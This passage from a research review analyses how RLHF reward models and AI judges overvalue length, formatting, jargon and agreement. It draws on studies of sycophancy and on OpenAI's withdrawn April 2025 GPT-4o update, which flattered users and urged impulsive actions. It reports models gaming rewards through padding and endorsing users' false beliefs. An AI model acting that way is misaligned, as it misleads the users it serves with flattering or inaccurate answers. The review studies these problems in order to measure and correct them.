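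These results fit a simple extension of the multitask argument. Removing the reward for length helps only if the reward model has learned to reward something else. The reward model for Stack had done so, but the one for WebGPT had learned to reward almost nothing besides length.

### What would count as diversion

These results do not show a diversion of effort from other qualities, because Singhal and colleagues measured only reward and overall preference, not separate qualities such as accuracy. The trained models also won more comparisons than the reference models.

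Comparing answers of equal length would miss the loss that the theory predicts. If a reward depends only on length, the exact solution for the trained model multiplies the probability of every answer of a given length by the same factor, so the mix of accurate and inaccurate answers among those of, say, 150 tokens stays the same. Suppose a reference model is right in 80 percent of its short answers to a question and 60 percent of its long ones, and writes equal numbers of each. Its accuracy is 70 percent. If training makes 90 percent of the answers long, accuracy falls to 62 percent, even though it is unchanged within each group.

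A proper test would therefore check every answer at whatever length the model writes it, using a measure that doesn't favour long answers. Equal-length comparisons are useful for a different question. In the Gaussian model with two attributes, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, quality at a given length changes by

β × (pay rate for quality) × (1 − ρ²)

This expression does not include the reward's weight on length, so a gain at equal length is evidence that the reward favors quality. The lack of such a gain on WebGPT suggests that the reward there favored little besides length. It remains unclear what happened to accuracy overall.

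### Judges that correct for length

Automatic judges can reward length as strongly as reward models do. In AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the baseline model was asked for as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50 to 64.3 percent. The win rate fell to 22.9 percent when the model was asked to be concise but still give all the necessary information.

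To correct for length, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the difference in length to zero and recalculate the win rate. With this correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent under the same prompts. The correction also raised the rank correlation with votes by Chatbot Arena users from 0.94 to 0.98. That improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Dubois and colleagues note that those users may have biases of their own.

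The correction is incomplete. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the length requested in the prompt still moved one model's corrected score from 23 to 29 percent.

A length-corrected win rate also cannot test for diversion. If a model's longer answers are less accurate and the judge marks them down for it, the regression tends to attribute the loss to length and remove it along with the judge's bias. The corrected rate estimates how two models would compare if they wrote equally long answers, but diversion concerns the answers they actually write.

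### Longer answers can be better answers

Treating length as pure bias assumes that people get nothing from the extra words. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, question this assumption even though their own method relies on it. They point out that people often rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a vague one, and that users sometimes ask for detail. The right correlation between length and reward may therefore be above zero.

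The baseline model's corrected score of 41.9 percent for concise answers could mean that the correction left some bias in place or that the short answers omitted useful information.

A sample answer from WebGPT shows that the effect can be mixed. The question asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The reference model answered in five words, choosing paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but added a long paragraph that wrongly attributed the separation to a magnetic force between the two metals.

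If the reference model's longer answers to a question tend to contain more of what people want, length and information are complements, and rewarding length increases both. The reward may still give length too much weight, so some counterfactual tests measure that weight directly by changing an answer's length and as little else as possible.

### Reward models that stop paying for length

The earliest of these attempts, *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), trained a large reward model together with a small one. The small model received deliberately garbled text, so it could learn little except simple patterns such as length. The two models predicted raters' choices jointly, which reduced the pressure in training for the large model to learn those patterns. The researchers then discarded the small model and trained a language model on the large one's reward. In one set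 of runs, its answers were about 15 percent shorter than after ordinary training. People still preferred the debiased model's answers, with a win rate of 57 percent when ties count as half.

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a reward model with two outputs whose sum has to predict which answer raters prefer. They trained one output to follow length as closely as possible and the other to be uncorrelated with it. They then discarded the length output and trained the language model on the other. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent, although raters had preferred the longer answer in 66 percent of the test pairs.

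Eight students then compared answers from language models trained with ODIN to answers of similar average length from models trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty. They preferred ODIN's answers, and by a wider margin at greater average lengths. They had been told to consider brevity, among other criteria. By the equal-length argument, this result suggests that ODIN's reward is a better incentive for qualities other than length, but it doesn't show that length had been crowding them out.

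Two methods from 2025 allow for more complicated links between length and reward. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides answers into length bands and penalizes the reward model when the distribution of its scores differs between bands. In the second method, Zhao and colleagues let a reward model acquire the usual length bias, then fitted a curve that predicted its scores from length alone. The curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and flattened after that. They then retrained the reward model so that its scores no longer followed the curve.

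A reward that gives length no weight can still be correlated with length. Suppose length and information each have a variance of 1 in the reference model's answers, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. If the reward gives information a weight of 1 and length a weight of zero, training raises information by β and length by 0.5β, because informative answers tend to be longer. To make the reward uncorrelated with length, developers would have to set the weight on length to −0.5. Length would then stay the same, but information would rise by only 0.75β, so full decorrelation gives up a quarter of the gain in information if longer answers really are more informative.

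### Did other qualities rise?

If length and some other quality are substitutes, that quality should rise when length stops earning reward. Wang and colleagues report win rates at different lengths but don't measure quality separately, and Shen and colleagues rely mainly on reward scores and overall preferences. The other two studies come closer to testing this.

Chen and colleagues ran the reference model and the trained models on four standard tests. The table shows the trained models that gave the longest answers of those tested, averaging 260 tokens compared with 220 for the reference model.

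| Test | Reference model | Ordinary reward | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 36.9 | 37.6 | 37.1 |
| DROP (reading and calculation) | 29.0 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 49.8 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 32.7 | 33.7 | 34.6 |

When length earned reward, only the DROP score fell below the reference model's, by less than a point. ODIN avoided most of that drop. The TruthfulQA score rose under both rewards, but by about a point more under ODIN. Substitute tasks would produce this pattern, but the differences are small and the table gives no margins of error.

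The test was also mild. The researchers chose these models from those with the best scores for their answer length, so their answers were only 18 percent longer than the reference model's, whereas WebGPT answers more than doubled in length. MMLU and this version of TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests, so they cannot detect errors that a model adds while padding a long answer.

Zhao and colleagues worked with much larger differences in length. They used the reward models to relabel 8,000 pairs of answers and trained two language models on the new labels by direct preference optimization. The debiased labels cut the average answer from 254 tokens to 174 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 267 to 189 for Gemma2-9B. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 4.44 to 4.82 for Qwen and from 3.53 to 3.99 for Gemma. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the share of prompts on which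 the models followed every instruction rose by 1.6 percentage points for both, which is only about eight more prompts each out of around 500.

The theory predicts these gains if length and quality are substitutes, but there is another possible explanation. Debiasing also made the reward model better at identifying quality. When people had preferred the shorter of two answers, the Qwen reward model scored that answer higher 65.7 percent of the time, up from 56.9 percent before debiasing. The reward for quality may therefore have risen as the reward for length fell, and a higher reward for quality would improve answers even if length and quality were independent.

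A plain length penalty makes a cleaner comparison because it changes only the reward for length. It lowered Qwen's scores on both tests and raised Gemma's. Zhao and colleagues do not report the reference models' scores on these tests, so their results cannot show whether ordinary training had pushed either quality below its starting level.

### Recent models

The language models in these training experiments had only 7 to 9 billion weights, so the results don't settle whether the much larger models of 2026 still write more than their users want. Answer length also depends on how a developer trains its model. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave answers less than half as long as those of one open model trained on preferences. When Dubois and colleagues corrected the rankings for length, GPT-4 rose 20 places and the open model fell eight. They suggest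 that developers of open models may have been exploiting the benchmark's bias toward long answers.

Newer reward models need not favour length either, as Nadaf's few comparisons with Skywork suggest.

### Verdict

There is good evidence that the reward overvalued length for the models in these studies. People preferred the shorter answers from the model that Shen and colleagues had trained on a debiased reward. In the Qwen experiment, answers became almost a third shorter, yet their win rate against the reference model rose from 61.7 to 67.3 percent, even without correcting for length and with a judge that tends to favour long answers. Most of the standard test scores in the ODIN study are consistent with other abilities failing to improve, as knowledge and reasoning barely changed. It remains unproven that rewarding length made other abilities worse. Only one of these studies compared separate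 abilities with those of the reference model. It found a small drop in one of four tests, and none of the tests checked whether free-form answers became less factually accurate as they grew longer.

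## Formatting, confident tone and jargon

Like extra length, lists, jargon and a confident tone can make an answer look better without making it more accurate. Researchers can use the same kind of counterfactual test as for length to check whether a reward gives these features too much weight.

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran such tests for five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. GPT-4o first answers a question and then rewrites its answer to amplify one feature, for example by replacing everyday words with technical terms. It then rewrites the amplified version to remove the feature. The researchers compare the two rewrites instead of comparing the first with the original, because a language model that rewrites a text also makes changes nobody asked for.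 These changes should be present in both rewrites and largely cancel out.

The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature and scored them with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. These judges were crowdworkers for every feature except vagueness. The vagueness questions were about language processing research, and the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

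The reward models gave the structured version the higher score in 89.5 percent of pairs, and people chose it about as often. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1 percent of pairs, but people chose it in only 33.7 percent. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 47.5 percent for the reward models and 20.9 percent for people. Across all five features, the reward models' scores went against the majority choice in 39.4 percent of pairs. This happened in about 15 percent of pairs for structure and over 50 percent for jargon and vagueness.

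Most of the agreement on structure comes from both sides usually favoring lists, so the low figure does not show that the reward models score lists higher when they are useful. Two judges who each picked the list at random 89.5 percent of the time would disagree on only 18.8 percent of pairs. Random choices at the two rates for jargon would produce 48.5 percent disagreement, so the reward models' scores matched people's choices on jargon no better than chance.

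The rewriting sometimes changes more than the feature being tested. In one published example, the longer version also contains more technical terms and a new detail about how long to exercise. In another, the vague answer is a series of labelled topics and the specific one is prose, so the vague answer's high score may partly reflect the reward models' preference for structure.

### Where the overpayment comes from

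On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of this gap in 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time. When only one was a list, they had chosen the list 65.5 percent of the time.

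Raters slightly favoured answers with jargon in ordinary comparisons, yet people rejected jargon when little else differed. Both can be true if jargon tends to appear in answers that are better for other reasons. Suppose raters value expertise at 1.2 units of reward and jargon at −0.3, and that 80 percent of answers with jargon are expert, compared with 40 percent of plain ones. Raters will then pick the answer with jargon about 54 percent of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula, although they dislike jargon itself. A reward model that cannot detect expertise will therefore give jargon a small positive weight. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) makes the general point that AI judges can learn to rely on a feature even if it doesn't influence people's choices.

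Much of the excess reward for padding and jargon therefore seems to come from fitting the reward model rather than from raters' taste. Better-informed raters would not remove it, because the raters in this example already judge correctly. But people like lists too, so a reward for lists is not necessarily excessive.

Some of the apparent exaggeration comes from how the experiment counts choices. A reward model that always scores lists slightly higher will pick the list in every pair, even if it predicts that only 55 percent of raters would. The 89.5 percent therefore doesn't measure how much extra reward a list gets. But this cannot explain the result for length, where most reward-model choices went the opposite way from most people's. The reward models were also trained on choices made by people other than the crowdworkers, so part of the gap may be a difference in taste between the two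 groups.

### Retraining the reward models

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models to keep preferring the other answer. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but the change varied widely between features.

| Feature | Change in how often the amplified version scored higher (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points, 95% interval) |
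|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Retraining made the reward models penalize structure, which people like, and this may have increased disagreement.

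Correcting for length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the reward models' average score on RewardBench by only about 0.9 percent. RewardBench is a general test of whether reward models rank better answers above worse ones, although Bharadwaj and colleagues call it a coarse measure of usefulness. The models evidently did not need these features to do well on the test.

### What leaderboard votes add

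Public leaderboards have far more votes than these experiments, but nobody controls how the answers differ. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, uses a Bradley-Terry regression to turn users' votes into ratings. LMSYS, which then ran the site, introduced style control in *Does style matter?* (2024). The method resembles Dubois and colleagues' correction for length. It added four features to the regression: the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

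The rankings changed considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249. Between equally rated models, an answer one standard deviation longer relative to its rival would win about 56 percent of votes. The coefficient for lists was 0.031, but it rose to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the regression, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

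These results seem to contradict the rewriting experiment, in which people usually rejected the longer version and nearly always chose the list. The most likely explanation is that longer answers on Arena usually contain more information, whereas GPT-4o's rewrites mainly added words. If so, style control removes some of the value of the content along with any bias. LMSYS acknowledges the problem, giving the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better.

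Later work has not solved this problem. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, found a correlation of −0.98 between a model's average formatting and the change in its rating under style control. This correlation is nearly automatic, because style control subtracts points in proportion to formatting. The study concludes that it cannot tell whether voters are biased toward formatting or whether formatting is a real sign of quality. Length is also not always the strongest feature. In *RSI Arena* (2026), based on just 795 votes, lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) had larger coefficients than length (0.17).

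*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended style control to emoji and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64 percent of votes, while emoji had almost no effect once the regression accounted for the other features. None of these regressions measures how confident an answer sounds, which is different from how positive it is. The evidence that a confident tone hides errors still comes mainly from Hosking and colleagues' raters. It concerns what people notice, not whether training makes models sound surer than their accuracy justifies.

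An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped after this correction. Meta had customized that version "to optimize for human preference", according to an LMArena statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025). LMArena changed its policies in response. A leaderboard that gives credit for style can thus encourage developers to train for it, much as a reward model encourages style directly.

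Style control was still in use in 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard went back to ratings without style control in August 2025 because style has different effects there, which implies that style control had become the default for ordinary chat. When a user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent model was missing from the public dataset of style-controlled ratings, Arena's staff added it. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for length and formatting, as well as for how long answers take to load.

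In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two other biases, one of which favoured the answer on the left. The following month it opened a leaderboard for AI agents that uses users' behaviour, such as whether they download the files an agent produces. This resembles finding a measure for a task that previously had none, whereas style control only stops rewarding the wrong one.

### AI judges and the weight of style

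AI judges seem to give style even more weight relative to accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to 500 questions with those of a baseline model. The judge scored style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness separately, then gave an overall verdict. Across the models tested, the correlation with the overall score, averaged over four judges, was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

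A correlation of 0.999 is suspiciously high. The same judge produced all the scores, so its "style" score may only reflect its general impression, as happened with Hosking and colleagues' human raters. A second experiment avoids this problem by altering the best-scoring model's answers in one way at a time.

| Change to every answer | Fall in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
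| Much shorter wording, same claims | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These changes are not equal in size, since a sarcastic tone affects a whole answer and a wrong fact affects only one claim. Even so, few people who commission a model would prefer an important error to a shorter answer. A language model trained on such a judge's choices would gain much more from adjusting its tone than from checking its facts.

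### Does polish displace substance?

Feuer and colleagues also measured how other abilities changed during preference training. They used direct preference optimization to train three models on the same preference data. All three were based on Llama 3 8B, but each had first been trained on a different set of example answers. The table shows their scores before and after preference training.

| Example answers | World knowledge | Following instructions | Safety | AI judge's score |
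|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

World knowledge fell below the reference model's level in all three cases, by more than the 0.5-point margin of error on each score, while the judge's score rose. Diversion would produce this pattern, but the experiment does not show that rewarding style caused the loss, because the preference data rewarded many things at once and there was no comparison run in which style was not rewarded. Feuer and colleagues point to the choice of data and training method as other possible causes, and some other methods did better in the same test.

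The rewriting experiments cannot fill this gap because they don't measure how lists and accuracy vary together in the reference model's own answers, which the covariance condition requires. They only test whether a reward model gives the same content a higher score when it is formatted as a list.

Training probably adds lists, headings and bold text as polish, with little loss of substance. The same facts fit in a list or a paragraph, and no study reviewed here found that formatted answers to a given question contain more errors than unformatted ones. Training may still reward formatting too much, and it clearly rewards jargon too much, since jargon makes an answer harder to follow even if it keeps every fact.

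Vagueness is the strongest candidate for a feature that crowds out another quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared specific and vague versions meant to be about equally long, so the vague one covered more topics by explaining each in less depth. If training makes answers vaguer in this way, they must become less specific. But they tested only reward models and AI judges, and did not train a language model to see whether its answers became vaguer.

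## Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a clearer test of the multitask argument than length or polish, because an answer that agrees with a user's false belief can't also be accurate. Shapira and colleagues use the word only for endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied, not for mistakes the model would make anyway. Other researchers also include excessive praise, emotional validation, avoiding disagreement, and accepting the way a user frames a question, even when no factual claim is involved. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures "inappropriate agreement", which is agreement with any claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction or qualification.

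Under the narrow definition, the relation between agreement and accuracy depends on whether the user is right. Suppose every answer either endorses the user's belief or corrects it. If the user is wrong, agreement and accuracy have a correlation of −1 across the reference model's answers to that prompt, so they are perfect substitutes. The effect of training then depends only on the reward for agreement minus the reward for accuracy, plus or minus any reward for the tone and length that usually come with each. If the user is right, the correlation is +1, and rewarding agreement makes the model more accurate.

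### What raters rewarded in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters preferred answers that agreed with the user, after controlling for truthfulness. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on these features correctly predicted the raters' choices in 71.3 percent of held-out comparisons, nearly as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

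Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. With the other features equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, and also if it was truthful. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 points, or about 0.24 units of reward under the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward for each of these two was positive but small. The ranking of the features varied with the details of the analysis, so the regression doesn't establish whether raters favour agreement or truth when the user is wrong. The control for truthfulness also depends on the accuracy of GPT-4's judgement of what is true.

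In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model would favor agreement over truth. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception. They chose the persuasive answer by generating 4,096 candidates and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. But the bare correction gave no reasons, so this figure doesn't separate a preference for agreement from a preference for detail. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, although it lost 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

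Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the beliefs themselves, and they could not look anything up. Their mistakes resemble those of the hurried raters described earlier more than they suggest a taste for flattery.

Optimizing for the Claude 2 reward had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. However, Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and during that training it became more likely to repeat the mistake about the poem and to tailor its feedback on an argument to whether the user liked it.

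### Agreement that deserved its reward

Many users are right, so raters who choose an answer that agrees with the user may be choosing the accurate one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore sorted comparisons from three datasets by whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
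|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement more when the claim was valid. Chatbot Arena is a large exception. Unlike the 2023 regression, these figures do not control for other qualities of the answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on data full of valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false beliefs. Reward models seem to have learned to favour jargon in much the same way.

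### When agreement earns the higher reward

Shapira and colleagues measured whether reward models score agreement or accuracy higher when a user seems to be wrong. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggests an answer to a factual question, and in others the user challenges the answer the model has just given. A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt, 64 when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, the largest with about 7 billion weights, then scored all the answers.

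On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for challenges than for suggestions. The researchers did not control for tone or length, which may have differed between the two instructions, so part of the gap may exist because the reward models favour answers that sound encouraging. Also, not every prompt contains a clear false belief. For example, one asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

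The researchers then split the prompts by whether agreeing with the user had the higher average reward, and ran best-of-N selection with a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had the higher reward, and less often on the others.

This supports a prediction that depends on the sign of the reward gap, and it counts against the blanket claim that RLHF crowds out truth. On most prompts, selecting for the same reward made the answers more truthful. But the total effect depends on more than the share of prompts on each side, because training changes little where the reference model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. Suppose agreement earns 0.6 more than correction on 35 of 100 prompts, where the reference model agrees half the time, and 0.6 less on the other 65, where it agrees 5 percent of the time. At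 β = 0.5, the ideal trained model agrees 57.4 percent of the time on the 35 prompts and 3.8 percent on the rest. Its overall agreement rate rises from 20.8 to 22.5 percent, even though the reward favours correction on almost two-thirds of the prompts.

One trained model fits this pattern. A version of Llama 3 trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts than the model it started from. This is only one pair of models, so the difference could have come from other details of the training.

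Counting raters' choices does not settle the sign of the gap either. Shapira and colleagues prove that the sign depends on the average log-odds (the logarithm of wins divided by losses) over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is so blatant that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of comparisons, but their average reward is 0.09 lower than that of corrections, because the rare lopsided losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

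Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that people rate agreement more highly when they wrote the prompt themselves, since they may hold the false belief. The high figure for invalid claims on Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own questions, fits this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

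Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from raising sycophancy on a given prompt:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(m1 / m0)

Here m1 is the average of exp(β × r) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and m0 is the same average over its correcting answers. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. For example, if every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1.4 and every correcting answer gets 1.0, the penalty is 0.4, which cancels the difference.

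With this penalty, the trained model agrees with the false belief exactly as often as the reference model did. Of all the models that meet this limit, it is the closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary training would have produced. The penalty changes how often the model agrees, but not its relative preferences among agreeing answers or among correcting ones, so a reward for clarity, for example, still works within each group. In multitask terms, the penalty prevents training from diverting effort away from correcting the false belief, but it does not increase correction, so any sycophancy the reference model already had remains.

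Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds sycophancy at its old level on average. They credit Papadatos and Freedman (2024) with showing that subtracting a similar signal reduces sycophancy under best-of-N selection, but they do not test their own penalty.

Either version of the penalty needs a detector that can recognize when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. The detector could be a language model, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the trained model's internal activity. An answer can endorse a belief through selective framing without saying that the user is right, and strong optimization may exploit the detector's mistakes. A detector that ignored whether the user was right would also penalize answers that correctly agree with the user. The penalty therefore requires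 a measure of accuracy on these prompts, which hurried raters fail to provide.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

After changing its reward signals, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, for sycophancy. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to roll it back three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

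OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the primary signal subtracts 0.5 from the score of an answer that endorses a false belief, and the thumbs signal adds 0.7. The answer loses 0.5 when the primary signal has all the weight, but gains 0.1 when the two signals are weighted equally, even though the primary signal still penalizes it by the same amount.

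The new version generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used for release decisions tracked sycophancy either. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had just become part of the reward, so they were a poor way to detect that the reward was at fault. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

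OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by changing the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It then restored the previous version of the model over about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

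The episode is strong evidence that the training rewarded pleasing users too heavily, because OpenAI rejected the result within days. The evidence that the thumbs signal caused this is weaker, since OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Its account gives no error rates for the two versions, so the loss of accuracy cannot be estimated from it.

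### Training for warmth

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) came closer to a direct test of diversion by changing one attribute, warmth, and measuring another, accuracy. The researchers collected 3,667 exchanges between people and language models, had the replies rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content, and trained five models, including Llama-8B and GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites. They then compared each model with its original version on questions that have checkable answers.

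| Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical reasoning (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.2 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |
| Average over all four | 7.4 |
| User also states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User also expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User also states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These increases are large relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4 to 35 percent. The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average. Warm models made more mistakes even when the user had stated no belief, so sycophancy in the narrow sense of agreeing with a user's stated beliefs accounts for only part of the loss of accuracy.

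Several controls point to warmth as the cause. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, apart from an 8.6-point fall for Llama-8B on one test. Warm models gave shorter answers, but their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations. Changes in those models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on new examples does not by itself explain the increase in errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, also raised errors, but less consistently.

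Warmth and accuracy behave here as substitutes should. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so the warm writing in a model's training data may be less candid than the rest. Training a model to be warmer could therefore also make it more evasive, even though the rewritten examples were meant to keep their content. The results for the cold models are consistent with this, since those models lost little accuracy and sometimes became more accurate.

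But the models learned warmth by imitating examples, without any reward for it. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, imitation moved models further from their starting point than reinforcement learning did, so rewarding warmth might do less damage. *Nature* published the warmth study in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

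### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Most tests of sycophancy are run only on finished models, so they cannot detect diversion. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. The table gives sycophancy scores, in percent, for the reference model and for the model after preference training.

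| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates the user or avoids a challenge | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in another four. Two of the three models became less sycophantic on the test in the first row, which is the closest to the narrow definition. Most of the sycophancy existed before preference training.

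Raters' preferences may still have shaped the earlier stages, because developers had frontier models write many of the example answers, and those models had themselves gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies agreement with the user. In all three preference datasets, the chosen answers activated this pattern more strongly on average than the rejected ones.

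The largest later increase came after preference training, when a final stage with checkable rewards raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions from 81.8 to 93.5 percent. If those rewards had nothing to do with opinions, this would resemble the teacher who neglects what the exam leaves out. But there was no comparison run, and the same kind of stage raised Tülu 3's score by only 1.5 points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared 20 pairs of rubrics by training a small Llama model with an AI judge. One rubric in each pair promoted a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, and the other promoted its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the rubric that promoted the value had led to more inappropriate agreement in all 20 pairs, with an average of 39.9 percent, against 36.9 percent for the opposing rubrics. Training with a neutral judge resulted in 37.9 percent. The gap between the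 paired rubrics grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3 points after 1,000.

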